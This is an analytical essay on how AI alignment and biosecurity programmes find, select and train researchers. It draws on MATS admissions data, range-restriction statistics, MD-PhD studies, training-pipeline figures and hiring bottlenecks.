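A funder with more money than good applicants can raise salaries and wait. It can also go looking for unusually able people, often while they are still at school or university, and try to interest them in the problem. The case for such a talent search depends on four claims:

1. A few researchers achieve far more than the rest.
2. It is possible to recognise such people early.
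3. They will take up a new subject if somebody introduces them to it.
4. They would not have found it without help.

The claims multiply, so one weak claim can undermine the whole case. Suppose a summer camp takes 40 teenagers. A quarter of them will become excellent researchers, a fifth of those will choose alignment, and half of those would have chosen it anyway. The camp has added one excellent researcher to the field ($40 \times 0.25 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1$). Whether that justifies the cost depends on how much more an excellent researcher achieves than an ordinary one.

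### Unequal output and early promise

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with $n$ papers fell roughly as $1/n^2$. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two papers, 4 had five, and 1 had ten. Later counts in other subjects found similarly lopsided patterns.

Ability explains only part of the inequality among senior researchers. Some of it arises after they are selected, because early success brings money, students and better colleagues, which make further success easier. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt showed this in 2018 with a Dutch grant for young scientists. Over the next eight years, applicants who narrowly won the grant received more than twice as much research money as applicants with nearly the same scores who narrowly missed it.

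Papers are also a crude measure in a young field, where one person who defines a workable problem can give dozens of others something to work on. In late 2025, MATS, the alignment fellowship that Marius Hobbhahn attended, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that people who set research agendas may be worth more to the field than people who carry out existing ones. But the employers mostly wanted to hire people who could run experiments quickly on an established agenda. Finding the few people who can set agendas may require different methods from finding good employees.

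The best-known evidence that ability shows early comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins in 1971. He gave 12- and 13-year-olds the math section of the SAT, a test for college applicants, and his successors followed several thousand high scorers for decades. They earned doctorates and patents far more often than the general population. Even among the top 1%, children with higher scores later did more research, which suggests that differences in ability still matter at that level.

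The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, offers a similar test. The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found that each extra point on the contest's 42-point scale was associated with about 3% more mathematics papers later in life. They also found that contestants from low-income countries published about a third fewer papers than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. That gap is the best argument for searching for talent, because it suggests that talent goes to waste even after it has been measured.

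These studies can't show that a high score causes a research career, since high scorers also got attention, scholarships and ambitious classmates. A study that begins with high scorers also can't count the good researchers whom the test would have missed. When the psychologist Lewis Terman tested Californian schoolchildren in the 1920s for a long study of the gifted, he turned away William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. None of the children he accepted won a Nobel Prize. Success in mathematics is also solitary and well defined, so it is a weaker guide to who will notice a neglected danger, and weaker still to who will persuade a health ministry to act on one.

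There is a little evidence from alignment itself. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 AI safety programmes, cites one senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers. The average rating hardly changed, and the typical person's rating moved by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. But the two who did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". One person's ratings prove little, and the best performers in any group of 60 will often be a surprise. Still, these ratings fit the general pattern that early judgements are informative about groups but unreliable about which individual will be exceptional.

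### Will they come, and would they have come anyway?

Myers's research on NIH grants suggests that established scientists need a lot of money to change topic. Students have less to give up, and a little exposure to a field may be enough to draw some of them in. Hobbhahn, who received a copy of *Superintelligence*, may be an example, but nobody has counted the people who received the same book and didn't enter the field.

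Trading firms and AI companies also recruit gifted mathematicians, and a teenager who learns at a camp that AI may transform the world could reasonably decide to help build it. People who think AI companies are moving too fast would say that a camp with that result did more harm than good. Biosecurity recruiters have a different worry, because the facts most likely to fascinate a clever 17-year-old biologist may be ones that people in the field would rather not spread.

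It has probably become harder to argue, at least in alignment, that recruits would not have entered the field anyway. Hardly anyone could have found the subject by accident in 2005, but by 2026 it was in the news every week and thousands of people were applying for places. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* quotes Jamie Bernardi, who used to run a large introductory course, as saying that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic". The audit also reports that 30% of MATS alumni who answered a survey said they would have taken part without a stipend.

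Enthusiasm is one of the few signs that an applicant will stay in the field, but the most enthusiastic applicants are also the most likely to have entered it without help. A programme that picks only them may have excellent alumni but little counterfactual impact. If it picks able sceptics instead, it will lose more of them, but those who stay are more likely to be people who would not have joined the field otherwise.

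### Where the searchers looked

Summer camps reach the youngest people. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) began in California in 2012 for mathematically gifted secondary-school students. Its European counterpart, ESPR, followed a few years later for people aged about 16 to 19. Both camps selected students through written applications and interviews, taught subjects such as probability, game theory and the psychology of decisions, and included discussion of AI. Open Philanthropy helped fund them. The organisers hoped that students who learned to think carefully about large problems alongside similar peers would later choose to work on important ones. It may take ten years to tell whether this worked.

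Olympiads already identify talented students, so people searching for talent don't have to test them. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund granted $28,000 to give olympiad medallists copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky that he published free online. Some donors thought this was a bizarre use of charitable money, though the grant was small, at about the cost of supporting one researcher for a few months. The Atlas Fellowship spent far more on the same sort of person, offering secondary-school students scholarships of $50,000 in 2022.

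University groups recruit more broadly. Students run them, usually for little or no pay, and invite other students to a weekly reading and discussion course. Many began as groups for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money, and later added courses on AI safety or biosecurity.

Open applications come last in the sequence and have grown fastest. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and about one in eighteen in summer 2026. A programme that popular has less need to search for people, and its main problem is choosing among applicants.

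Biosecurity could look for recruits in neighbouring professions. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship began in 2012 with money from the US Department of Defense, and was managed by the former Hopkins group, by then part of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The UPMC Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative Class of 2015 Yearbook* describes how applicants competed for places and how senior people from government, industry and universities, including Tara O'Toole, advised the programme. The fellowship was part-time, with workshops in spring and autumn, so fellows could keep their jobs.

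The 28 fellows of 2015 were early-career professionals. Several already managed biological projects for the Defense Department, and others did emergency planning at city or national health bodies. The group also included an ethicist who studied risky virus research, a microbiologist at a Canadian cleaning-products company, and Seth Baum, who ran a small institute on global catastrophic risks. Kettner Griswold, the chief technology officer of a DNA-synthesis company, had led a team in iGEM, a student synthetic-biology competition that is the closest thing biosecurity has to an olympiad.

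Selectors can judge mid-career people by what they have already done, which avoids most of the guesswork involved in choosing teenagers. But it is harder to claim that a fellowship had counterfactual impact on them, because someone who already runs biosecurity projects at the Pentagon does not need a fellowship to enter the field. Choosing insiders still made sense for this programme, since its purpose was partly to introduce such people to one another and to strengthen the Defense Department's own workforce.

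### How MATS chose its fellows in 2026

The fullest account of selection in either field is an analysis MATS (2026) produced in May to help design its next round. It is unsigned and has not been peer-reviewed, and MATS was judging its own procedure. But several of the findings are unflattering to MATS, which is some reason to trust it.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then graded the remaining applications. Some 600 people went on to the mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers. For applicants who wanted to do experimental research, the largest group, the grades went into a composite score on a scale from 0 to 4:

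$$C = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S$$

Here $R$ is research skill, $T$ is technical skill (programming, machine learning and mathematics) and $S$ is soft skills. Before adding them up, MATS multiplied $R$ by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how close the applicant's experience was to the research they were applying to do. An applicant with 4 for research and 3 for everything else would have a composite of 3.5 if her research was in a closely related subject. If it was in a distant one, $R$ would fall to 2.4 and her composite to 2.7. So the formula penalizes outstanding people from other subjects, which would hinder a talent search meant to bring them in.

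MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* uses a measure called AUC to test whether the composite predicted the mentors' choices. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one mentor ranked has a higher composite score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants for experimental research and 0.68 among the 791 who reached the mentors.

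The second figure is fairer because most applicants with low composites never reached a mentor, so no mentor could rank them. Including them makes the score look better at predicting a result that it helped cause. (The count of 791 is higher than the 600 in the summary partly because MATS let some people through by other routes.) An AUC of 0.68 means the composite put the two applicants in the right order about two times in three. That is useful for a first cut but too weak to decide between two good candidates.

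Some of the exceptions did well. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors ranked five of the 14 applicants passed to them because of their coding test scores, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had got through in the normal way. Another 14 had missed the required standard but had trained with Neel Nanda, and eight of these were ranked, mostly through his separate process. The numbers are tiny, but they show that the composite missed people whom mentors wanted.

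The applicants mentors want at the start may also differ from those who turn out well. The 2026 fellows had only just begun, so MATS looked at mentors' ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts. The table combines results from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, on a commercial coding test, and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*.

| Cohort | How well the coding test predicted admission (AUC) | Correlation of the coding test with mentors' ratings | Share of the variance in ratings explained by all application features |
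|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 26% |

The coding test predicted who got in, which is unsurprising because reviewers could see the scores. It did not predict how well people did once admitted.

The last column is harder to interpret. MATS's summary says that application features explain "at most ~25%" of the variance, but two of the three figures are higher. The figures are also imprecise because each is based on fewer than 70 fellows. MATS's list suggests that it used nine features in cohort 8, and nine features unrelated to performance would have explained about 14% of the variance in that cohort by chance.

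The ratings are also flawed. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but the four scores were correlated, and a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the differences. A mentor who likes a fellow probably gives them higher scores on everything. Some of what the application failed to predict may therefore be noise in the ratings, which no admissions process could have predicted.

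### Why a good test can look useless

Based on this evidence, MATS recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but the near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because MATS could only rate the people it had admitted. When everyone in a sample has a high score, the scores differ too little to predict much, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

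Suppose a test score has a correlation of $r$ with performance among all applicants, and a programme admits only the top scorers. The correlation among the people admitted is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where $u$ is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among those admitted, divided by the spread among all applicants. MATS made about 120 offers to 2,200 people, or 5.5%. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 5.5% are bunched so closely that $u$ is about 0.37. A test with a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants, which would be very good for a selection test, then has a correlation of

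$$r' = \frac{0.5 \times 0.37}{\sqrt{1 - 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.37^2}} \approx 0.21$$

among the fellows. With 60 fellows, a study would fail to find a statistically significant correlation of that size about two times in three.

Yet the test in this example is useful, because the people it admits would perform, on average, one standard deviation better than the average applicant. Someone who looked only at the fellows would see almost none of that benefit and might abolish the test.

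Reviewers considered the real coding test alongside several other things, so scores among the fellows would have been less tightly bunched than in the example, and range restriction would have hidden less of any correlation. The correlation averages about −0.09 over the three cohorts, and the combined samples are large enough to make a true correlation of 0.2 unlikely. But reviewers who admit a poor programmer usually have a reason, such as an outstanding research record. Weak coding scores among the fellows would therefore tend to go with other strengths, which could push the correlation to zero or below even if coding ability helps.

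So the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the recommendation, which is that MATS has little reason to prefer the better coder among people who are already strong enough to be admitted. These data can't show whether it could safely admit people who can barely program. MATS recognised this problem in another analysis, *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, which found almost no correlation (0.05) between the composite and the results of a work test designed by Anthropic. But only 87 applicants had taken the test, and the analysis says that the correlation would probably be higher in the full population.

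### Future doctors and Yale students

A much larger study of American medical training reached a similar result. MD-PhD programmes train doctors who also do research, so, like fellowships in alignment or biosecurity, they have to guess which students will still be researchers many years later. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) studied 4,659 graduates of 80 programmes. College grades, scores on the medical admission test and time spent working before medical school, even in combination, did not predict who would finish quickly, take a research job or spend at least half their time on research. Comparing only the top and bottom fifths of scores did not change the result.

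For 593 students at two medical schools, Brass and colleagues also had the admissions committees' overall scores, which took account of essays and interviews. These scores did not help predict who would drop out or how much the students would publish. Brass and colleagues suggest that the scores of accepted applicants may have varied too little. *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*, an earlier study at Vanderbilt University, has the same limitation because it also included only enrolled students.

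Range restriction is a less convincing explanation here than at MATS, though. About 1,800 people apply to these programmes each year and 700 enter. If committees chose purely by a score that correlated 0.5 with later success, the correlation among entrants would still be about 0.3, which would be easy to detect in a study of more than 4,000 people. Above a fairly modest level, grades and test scores are probably poor predictors of who will remain a researcher.

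Brass and colleagues counted graduates as successful if they had a job in a university, government agency, research institute or drug company, and 80% did. That standard is too broad to separate great researchers from competent ones, which a talent search has to do. The studies of gifted children measured rarer achievements, such as patents, and found that early scores did help predict them. Both findings can be true if test scores matter little for staying in research but more for reaching the top of it.

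The effective altruism group at Yale ran into the problem on a much smaller scale. It had advised other student groups to be selective about who joined their discussion courses, and it interviewed its own applicants and scored them on six qualities. The organisers then noticed that some people who had barely got in had become extremely active members, so they checked whether the scores predicted involvement. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports correlations between interview score and later involvement of −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07 in four cohorts of no more than 17 people each.

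One reader compared this to professional basketball, where height has little to do with pay among players but teams are still right to choose tall people. The organisers answered that in two of the four terms they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so leaving out the rejected applicants could not have hidden much of a correlation. The small sample size is a bigger problem. For the second cohort, the true correlation could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.37 to 0.69, so the interviews could have favoured the wrong people or predicted involvement very well. Involvement was also an odd measure of success, because it ranked the future president of the student group at the top and could have ranked a student who left to work full-time on pandemic prevention near the bottom.

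Even so, the group's decision made sense. Interviews took a lot of time, two years of them had shown no sign of a benefit, and adding a place to a discussion course takes few extra resources. The organisers decided to accept everyone who met a basic standard, up to about 30 people, and to promise any others a place later. MATS can't do the same, because each fellow takes up the time of an experienced researcher, and experienced researchers are the field's scarcest resource, so even a weak predictor may be worth using there.

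Readers of the Yale study also suggested that a better experiment would be to admit some applicants at random from across the whole range of scores and see how they do. Either fellowship could try this with a handful of places. It would mean turning away a few stronger applicants, and MATS in particular would have to spend mentors' time on the experiment.

### When insiders vouch for applicants

Employers in AI safety have largely given up on formal measures for judging candidates. The people MATS interviewed in 2025 relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". The interviewees felt they couldn't risk a bad hire because they had so few senior people to supervise new staff.

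The same preference shows up in admissions. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who did not. About one applicant in nine had such a referee, but these applicants made up a quarter of those the mentors ranked.

Perhaps those applicants were better. They had often done relevant work already, which a referee who knows the field can judge. In the previous cohort, mentors rated the 32 fellows with an insider referee slightly higher than the 54 without, at 7.65 against 7.31 out of 10. But MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that once it took the reviewers' scores into account, knowing the type of referee did not help predict the mentors' ratings. That is one small cohort, and again it includes only people who got in.

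When a field asks applicants for a reference from someone it already knows, the people most likely to lose out are those who have never had the chance to impress an insider, such as a strong physicist in Nairobi or a software engineer who can't afford to do an unpaid project in Berkeley. A talent search could help these people most, because they are the least likely to enter the field without one. Requiring the reference therefore wastes much of the money spent on finding overlooked people.

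Other filters have a similar effect. MATS scored applicants out of 100 on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering, according to its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* This may identify people who have thought about the subject, but it also favours those who reached the usual conclusions. *Sociodemographic factors and research experience* (Williams, Granovetter and colleagues, 2024) found that acceptance to American MD-PhD programmes was associated with research experience, publications and higher family income. Students from richer families can more easily spend a summer in a laboratory for little or no pay.

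Nationality is an additional barrier in biosecurity. The 2015 class of Emerging Leaders came from the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain, and its programme included visits to the Pentagon and to Porton Down, the British military laboratory. A defence agency has obvious reasons to invite close allies, but a new pathogen could first appear almost anywhere, and such a programme will rarely find the doctor or laboratory technician who is there when it does.

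Some of the employers MATS interviewed proposed four-week work trials. These would let them try out four or five times as many candidates as a longer fellowship, though the candidates would finish less research. A trial would give an outsider what these employers value most, a reference from someone in the field who has watched them work. It would help only people who could take a month away from a job or family, and someone would still have to decide whom to invite.

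## Training programmes and the route to a research job

The talent pipeline is the sequence of steps that takes people from first contact with a field to a job in it. In alignment, most of these steps are short programmes outside universities, and most of the programmes are less than ten years old. Kairos and Constellation describe the usual route for a researcher as an online course from BlueDot Impact, a programming bootcamp called ARENA, a part-time project through SPAR, a full-time fellowship at MATS and then a junior research post. Both organisations know the route well, since Kairos runs SPAR and supports student groups, and many researchers work at Constellation's office in Berkeley. ML4Good also runs bootcamps, which are shorter than ARENA, and AI Safety Camp organises part-time projects online.

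### The alignment route, step by step

| Step | Length | Terms | Recent intake | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student group | A weekly meeting for a term | Free | Kairos supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in autumn 2025 | A course or bootcamp |
| BlueDot Impact course | 25 to 40 hours | Free | Over 10,000 people since 2022 | A bootcamp or project |
| ML4Good bootcamp | About nine days | Participants pay for travel | About 20 per camp | A project |
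| ARENA bootcamp | Five weeks, full-time | Housing provided | 26 finished in June 2026 | A fellowship or engineering job |
| SPAR project | Three months, 5 to 20 hours a week | Free | More than 130 projects in spring 2026 | A fellowship |
| AI Safety Camp project | Three months, online | Stipends of $1,000 to $1,500, if donors cover them | About 150 people in early 2026 | A fellowship or further research |
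| MATS fellowship | 10 to 12 weeks, full-time | $5,000 to $6,400 a month, with housing and meals | 120 people in summer 2026 | A 6–12 month extension, then a job |

BlueDot Impact lets anyone reuse the materials for its four courses if they make clear who is running the sessions, so student groups don't have to write their own syllabus. A student can therefore do much the same reading on campus or online. Most people start with the course described in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, which helps them choose between technical research, governance, biosecurity and starting something new. They can then take a more specialised course, such as the 40-hour *Frontier AI Governance*, over six days or six weeks.

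An extra place on an online course costs little, so these courses take more people than any other stage of the route. BlueDot Impact claims that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. That claim must cover a narrower group of graduates or a wide range of roles, because 25% of all 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, and BlueDot itself says the field employs only a few thousand. BlueDot also offers career-transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who want to leave a job first.

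A bootcamp teaches practical skills that a discussion course can't. At ARENA, participants program in pairs. They build a small language model from scratch, learn ways to examine what happens inside one, train systems that learn by trial and error, design tests of what models can do, and finish with a project of their own. ARENA reports that 571 people applied for its May and June 2026 course, its largest applicant pool so far. It selected 35, of whom eight couldn't come and one left partway through. The previous course drew about 370 applications and had 29 participants, so the number of places did not grow with demand.

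The 26 people who finished ARENA rated their own skill at testing language models on a ten-point scale, and their average rating rose from 3.7 to 7.3. They guessed that learning everything alone would have taken about ten weeks. One wrote that the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Six had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Two others said that being there had led directly to a hiring process. Eight of the 26 had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships, so ARENA also serves as further training for people already in the field.

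The next step is a supervised research project. SPAR offers projects that people can do alongside a job or a degree, and these end with a demonstration day that employers attend. Mentors are asked for two to ten hours a week. SPAR looks for mentors with about as much experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a former MATS fellow, so someone who finishes a fellowship can soon supervise people at an earlier stage.

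AI Safety Camp puts participants in teams and is cheap to run. It told donors that $40,000 would pay for 25 projects and $300,000 for 40 projects with stipends. The larger budget works out to about $2,000 each for 150 people. A MATS fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, according to MATS, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager. That makes a MATS fellow at least 13 times as expensive as an AI Safety Camp participant. MATS fellows work full-time beside experienced researchers, while AI Safety Camp participants may never meet their teammates in person.

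MATS pairs its fellows with mentors from AI companies, non-profits and the UK AI Security Institute. MATS's *Summer 2026* promises each fellow at least an hour a week with a mentor, and most also meet a research manager weekly. Fellows write a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. About 80% of those who apply for an extension get one. GovAI, a centre that left Oxford in 2021, and ERA in Cambridge run fellowships of similar length. GovAI concentrates on governance, while ERA takes both governance and technical researchers.

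After a fellowship, people apply to the non-profits, companies and government institutes that employ alignment researchers, start a doctorate, or found their own organisations. MATS says that 75% of the people who finished its programme before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, though some of them would have entered the field anyway.

Taking a six-week course, ARENA, a SPAR project and a 12-week MATS fellowship without a break would take about eight months, or 14 to 20 months with an extension. In practice, waiting for programmes to start adds a good deal of time. Applications for the MATS fellowship starting on 19 January 2027 were due by 6 September 2026. Even so, the route is much shorter than a doctorate, and people can test their interest at each step before committing further.

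### Do fellows go round in circles?

Few people seem to go through the full sequence of training programmes. Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships that should lead straight to a job, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. He found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty (12.4%) had done one before, and 72 (11.1%) did one after.

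| Fellowship | People | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay found only 13 people who had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, and seven between ARENA and MATS. Some of the 218 MATS fellows took part before SPAR or ARENA existed, and others may have left a part-time project off their profiles. But most fellows apparently came from outside the sequence that Kairos and Constellation describe, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that the field only recruits people it has already trained. In governance, 13 people had moved directly between ERA and GovAI, the same number as between SPAR and MATS, although GovAI's fellowship is about half the size of MATS.

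Clay thought it inefficient that 72 fellows, more than a tenth of the total, went on to another fellowship. Each took a place and a mentor's time that a newcomer might have had. But they may have taken a second fellowship because jobs were scarce and nobody had hired them.

A reader replied that a fellowship combines mentoring with money for changing careers, and that three months will be enough for some people, others will need six, and some will never make the move. The MATS extension, which keeps fellows on for another six to 12 months, supports this view. A MATS fellow who stays on counts as having done one fellowship, while someone who spends three months at ERA and three at GovAI counts as having done two, despite less training. This may partly explain why so few MATS fellows do another fellowship afterwards.

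The reader's interpretation seems more likely for most of these people. Thirteen people must have done fellowships both before and after, since 80 did one before, 72 did one after, and 139 did at least one. These 13 are only 2% of the total, and some of them may have had good reasons. The true share who do another fellowship will be higher than 11.1%, because Clay included people who were still in a fellowship or had only just left. He also used AI tools to extract some of the data and regarded his quicker estimates as rough. Settling the question would require finding out whether people who did a second fellowship had looked for jobs first, and whether they found one afterwards.

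### What limits the number of new researchers

A simple model helps to show where an extra programme would be useful. Let $T$ be the number of applicants each year who are trained well enough to start supervised research, $M$ the number of people whom mentors can take on, and $P$ the number of junior posts that employers have open. The number of new researchers, $R$, can't be larger than any of these:

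$$R = \min(T, M, P)$$

Suppose introductory courses have 1,000 places and a fifth of participants become ready for research, so that $T = 200$. Forty mentors can each take two people, so $M = 80$, and employers have 120 posts. The field gains 80 researchers. If a funder then doubles the course places, $T$ rises to 400, but the field still gains 80 researchers, and mentors turn away 320 trained applicants instead of 120. If the funder instead found 20 more mentors, $M$ would rise to 120 and the field would gain 40 more researchers. More mentors beyond that would not help until employers created more posts.

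The model doesn't account for differences in quality between applicants. Mentors filling 80 places may be able to choose better people from 400 applicants than from 200, if their selection methods are good enough. The model also counts everyone who doesn't get a research job as a loss, though some will use what they learned as civil servants or journalists.

Alignment doesn't seem to lack trained applicants, at least for research. ARENA selected about one applicant in 16, and MATS is slightly more selective. It is harder to tell whether the field lacks mentors. 87 people applied to mentor in MATS's winter 2024–25 programme, and together they wanted to supervise 223 fellows, while MATS had planned for only 80. Twelve advisers from the field rated the would-be mentors out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who scored seven or more and some who scored between five and seven, especially in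 neglected areas. It ended up with 38 mentors or mentoring groups and 77 fellows. For the following summer, 115 people applied to be mentors.

There was no shortage of people willing to mentor. MATS set its cut-offs partly by quality and partly by how many fellows it wanted, so its own capacity was at least part of the limit. The minimum time needed is also small. At one hour a week for 12 weeks, 120 fellows need 1,440 hours of mentoring, which is less than a year's work for one person. Many mentors give more. At the Alignment Research Center, two or three hours a week is not uncommon, and mentors elsewhere answer questions between meetings or comment on drafts. But programmes seem to lack researchers whose judgement others trust enough to put them in charge of a newcomer's first project. Neel Nanda alone has supervised about 60 MATS fellows.

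Research jobs may now be the tighter limit. Kairos and Constellation estimate that more than 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and that the field employs a few thousand researchers. If it employs 3,000, and only 1,000 of this year's fellows want research jobs, it would have to grow by a third in a year to hire them all. This comparison is rough, because the fellowship total probably includes many part-timers, students who will return to their degrees, and people doing a second fellowship. But employers also tell Kairos and Constellation that an advertisement for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A new researcher usually needs a senior researcher as a supervisor, so a shortage of trusted supervisors can hold people up both at the fellowship stage and when they look for a job.

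### Too many researchers, too few people to run things?

The main reason to think that the pipeline trains the wrong mix of people is that founders and managers create the posts that researchers fill. Kairos and Constellation count about seven fellowships for everyone else, with around 300 places in 2026, compared with the 2,000 or more research fellows. They think all the programmes together lead to only five to ten new generalists a year in field-building jobs. They use "generalists" to mean people who can run a variety of projects, such as programme managers, recruiters, grantmakers and chiefs of staff. They say that such a job may attract hundreds of applicants, but that often no more than five meet the basic requirements.

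They offer several reasons for the imbalance. A junior researcher can see what to do next, and each fellowship is a credential that the next employer will recognise. Someone who would make a good manager has no such clear series of steps. The usual way in has been to run a strong university group and hope that a field-building organisation notices. Employers don't want to give an important operational job to an untested person, and there are few places where people can prove themselves first. Ambitious people therefore take a research fellowship, even when research doesn't suit them.

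Kairos and Constellation base this on two years of running programmes and conversations with about 30 senior people. In the same announcement, they promoted a new programme, the Generator Residency, which planned to take 15 to 30 generalists for three months in the summer of 2026, give each of them a project and a budget, and help them find jobs. Having a programme to promote doesn't make them wrong, since people who see a gap often try to fill it. But nobody has yet counted vacancies and qualified applicants across the field, and most of the evidence is what employers say.

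Kairos and Constellation distinguish two kinds of operational work to explain how there can be a shortage of staff when hundreds of people apply. They think a lawyer or an accountant can do the job well without knowing much about AI safety, but a programme manager must care about the field's aims and understand it well enough to spot opportunities that an outsider would miss. This is plausible, but it means that the shortage depends on the standard employers set. If they could teach a good manager what she needs to know in a month, many of the rejected applicants would qualify.

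Their bolder claim is that an extra researcher now adds less than before, especially one outside the top 10%. They also think AI systems may automate safety research before most other work, which would reduce the value of training junior researchers today. They say only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, and don't claim that generalists matter more.

Research fellowships produce some founders. MATS says that about 10% of its 527 alumni, or around 50 people, have co-founded AI safety start-ups. One of them is Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. MATS also added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn 2026 programme. So the contrast between training researchers and training founders can be overstated, particularly for research organisations, whose founders need to know what good research looks like.

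Policy has a similar shortage. Many fellowships teach people to write papers about AI governance, but fewer teach them who drafts a bill or whether to approach a legislator or a legislative staffer. Kairos and Constellation think there are already more good policy ideas than people able to get governments and companies to adopt them. MATS is looking for applicants with experience that students are unlikely to have, in national security, US-China relations, or nuclear policy.

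### Experienced people at the door

If the field lacks managers and people who know government, it could hire them from other professions. Two people who were trying to move into AI safety studied why this is so difficult. In the first half of their project, they held seven interviews with people who ran or hired for AI safety organisations and received one written reply. Later in 2026, they interviewed 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven more people on the hiring side.

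The professionals averaged about 15 years' experience, in fields such as law, government, technology and health care. Thirteen said this career change was the most complicated they had ever made. One senior applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of written tests and a work trial. Others received no explanation when an organisation turned them down, or couldn't tell what would impress employers. Hiring managers often asked applicants which events and programmes they had attended, although attendance reflects someone's social connections more than their skills. Seven reached a point where carrying on no longer seemed sustainable, and five started their own projects.

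Employers had reasons to be cautious about hiring. One received 670 applications for one job. Some applicants had obviously used AI to fit their CVs to the advertisement and couldn't talk about the experience they had listed. One organisation found that people with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less suitable background did very well. Several employers preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk a bad hire. But if they believe advanced AI may arrive within a few years, they also lose valuable time by leaving a post empty.

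The employers disagreed about how much an outsider has to learn. Several thought a capable senior person could pick up enough about AI safety in weeks, and one had hired someone with no background in the field who quickly made the organisation more efficient. A reader who had experience running a small AI safety group doubted this, and thought such people would need a lot of individual mentoring that nobody currently gives. Employers could test this by hiring a few senior outsiders and a few people from the field for similar jobs, then comparing them after six months.

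These interviews show what can go wrong, but not how often. The interviewers found most of the professionals through their own first article about the problem, and people with a bad experience were more likely to respond to it. They also disclosed a personal interest in the result. One small research organisation told them it had no shortage, because it had just filled a vacancy through a personal recommendation. Both sides may be right, since a recommendation can fill a post quickly while good outsiders are still looking for work in the field.

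The wasted effort is easier to estimate. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, the 499 who are rejected waste 1,996 hours. Even if only a tenth of the applications are serious, that is about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. One interviewee suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, which used to bring graduates from any subject into the US government. Applicants took a single assessment that every federal agency accepted, and those who passed could try out a government job for two years. AI safety has no single employer that could set such an assessment, but a group of organisations could agree to share one.

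### Why biosecurity's route is longer

A public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience wrote that several people in AI safety had told her former government employees were too rigid for the field. In biosecurity, however, government experience is one of the most useful things an applicant can have. Biosecurity work also often requires formal qualifications that a three-month fellowship cannot provide.

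Studying dangerous pathogens in the United States usually requires a doctorate, which takes five or six years. Researchers also need months of supervised practice before they can work safely in a high-containment laboratory, and the government runs a security check on anyone who will handle the most dangerous agents. Work on secret defence programmes requires a security clearance, which takes more time and is normally open only to citizens. People who prefer policy may take a master's degree in public health or biodefence and then a junior government post. Doctors and scientists can also join the Epidemic Intelligence Service, a two-year government programme, started in 1951, that trains people to investigate outbreaks.

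Universities and governments therefore provide most of the kind of training for biosecurity that BlueDot, ARENA and MATS provide for alignment. They also award qualifications that employers outside biosecurity accept. But they take years to train people in response to a new danger. A student who decided to become a virologist when Covid-19 appeared may only just have finished a doctorate.

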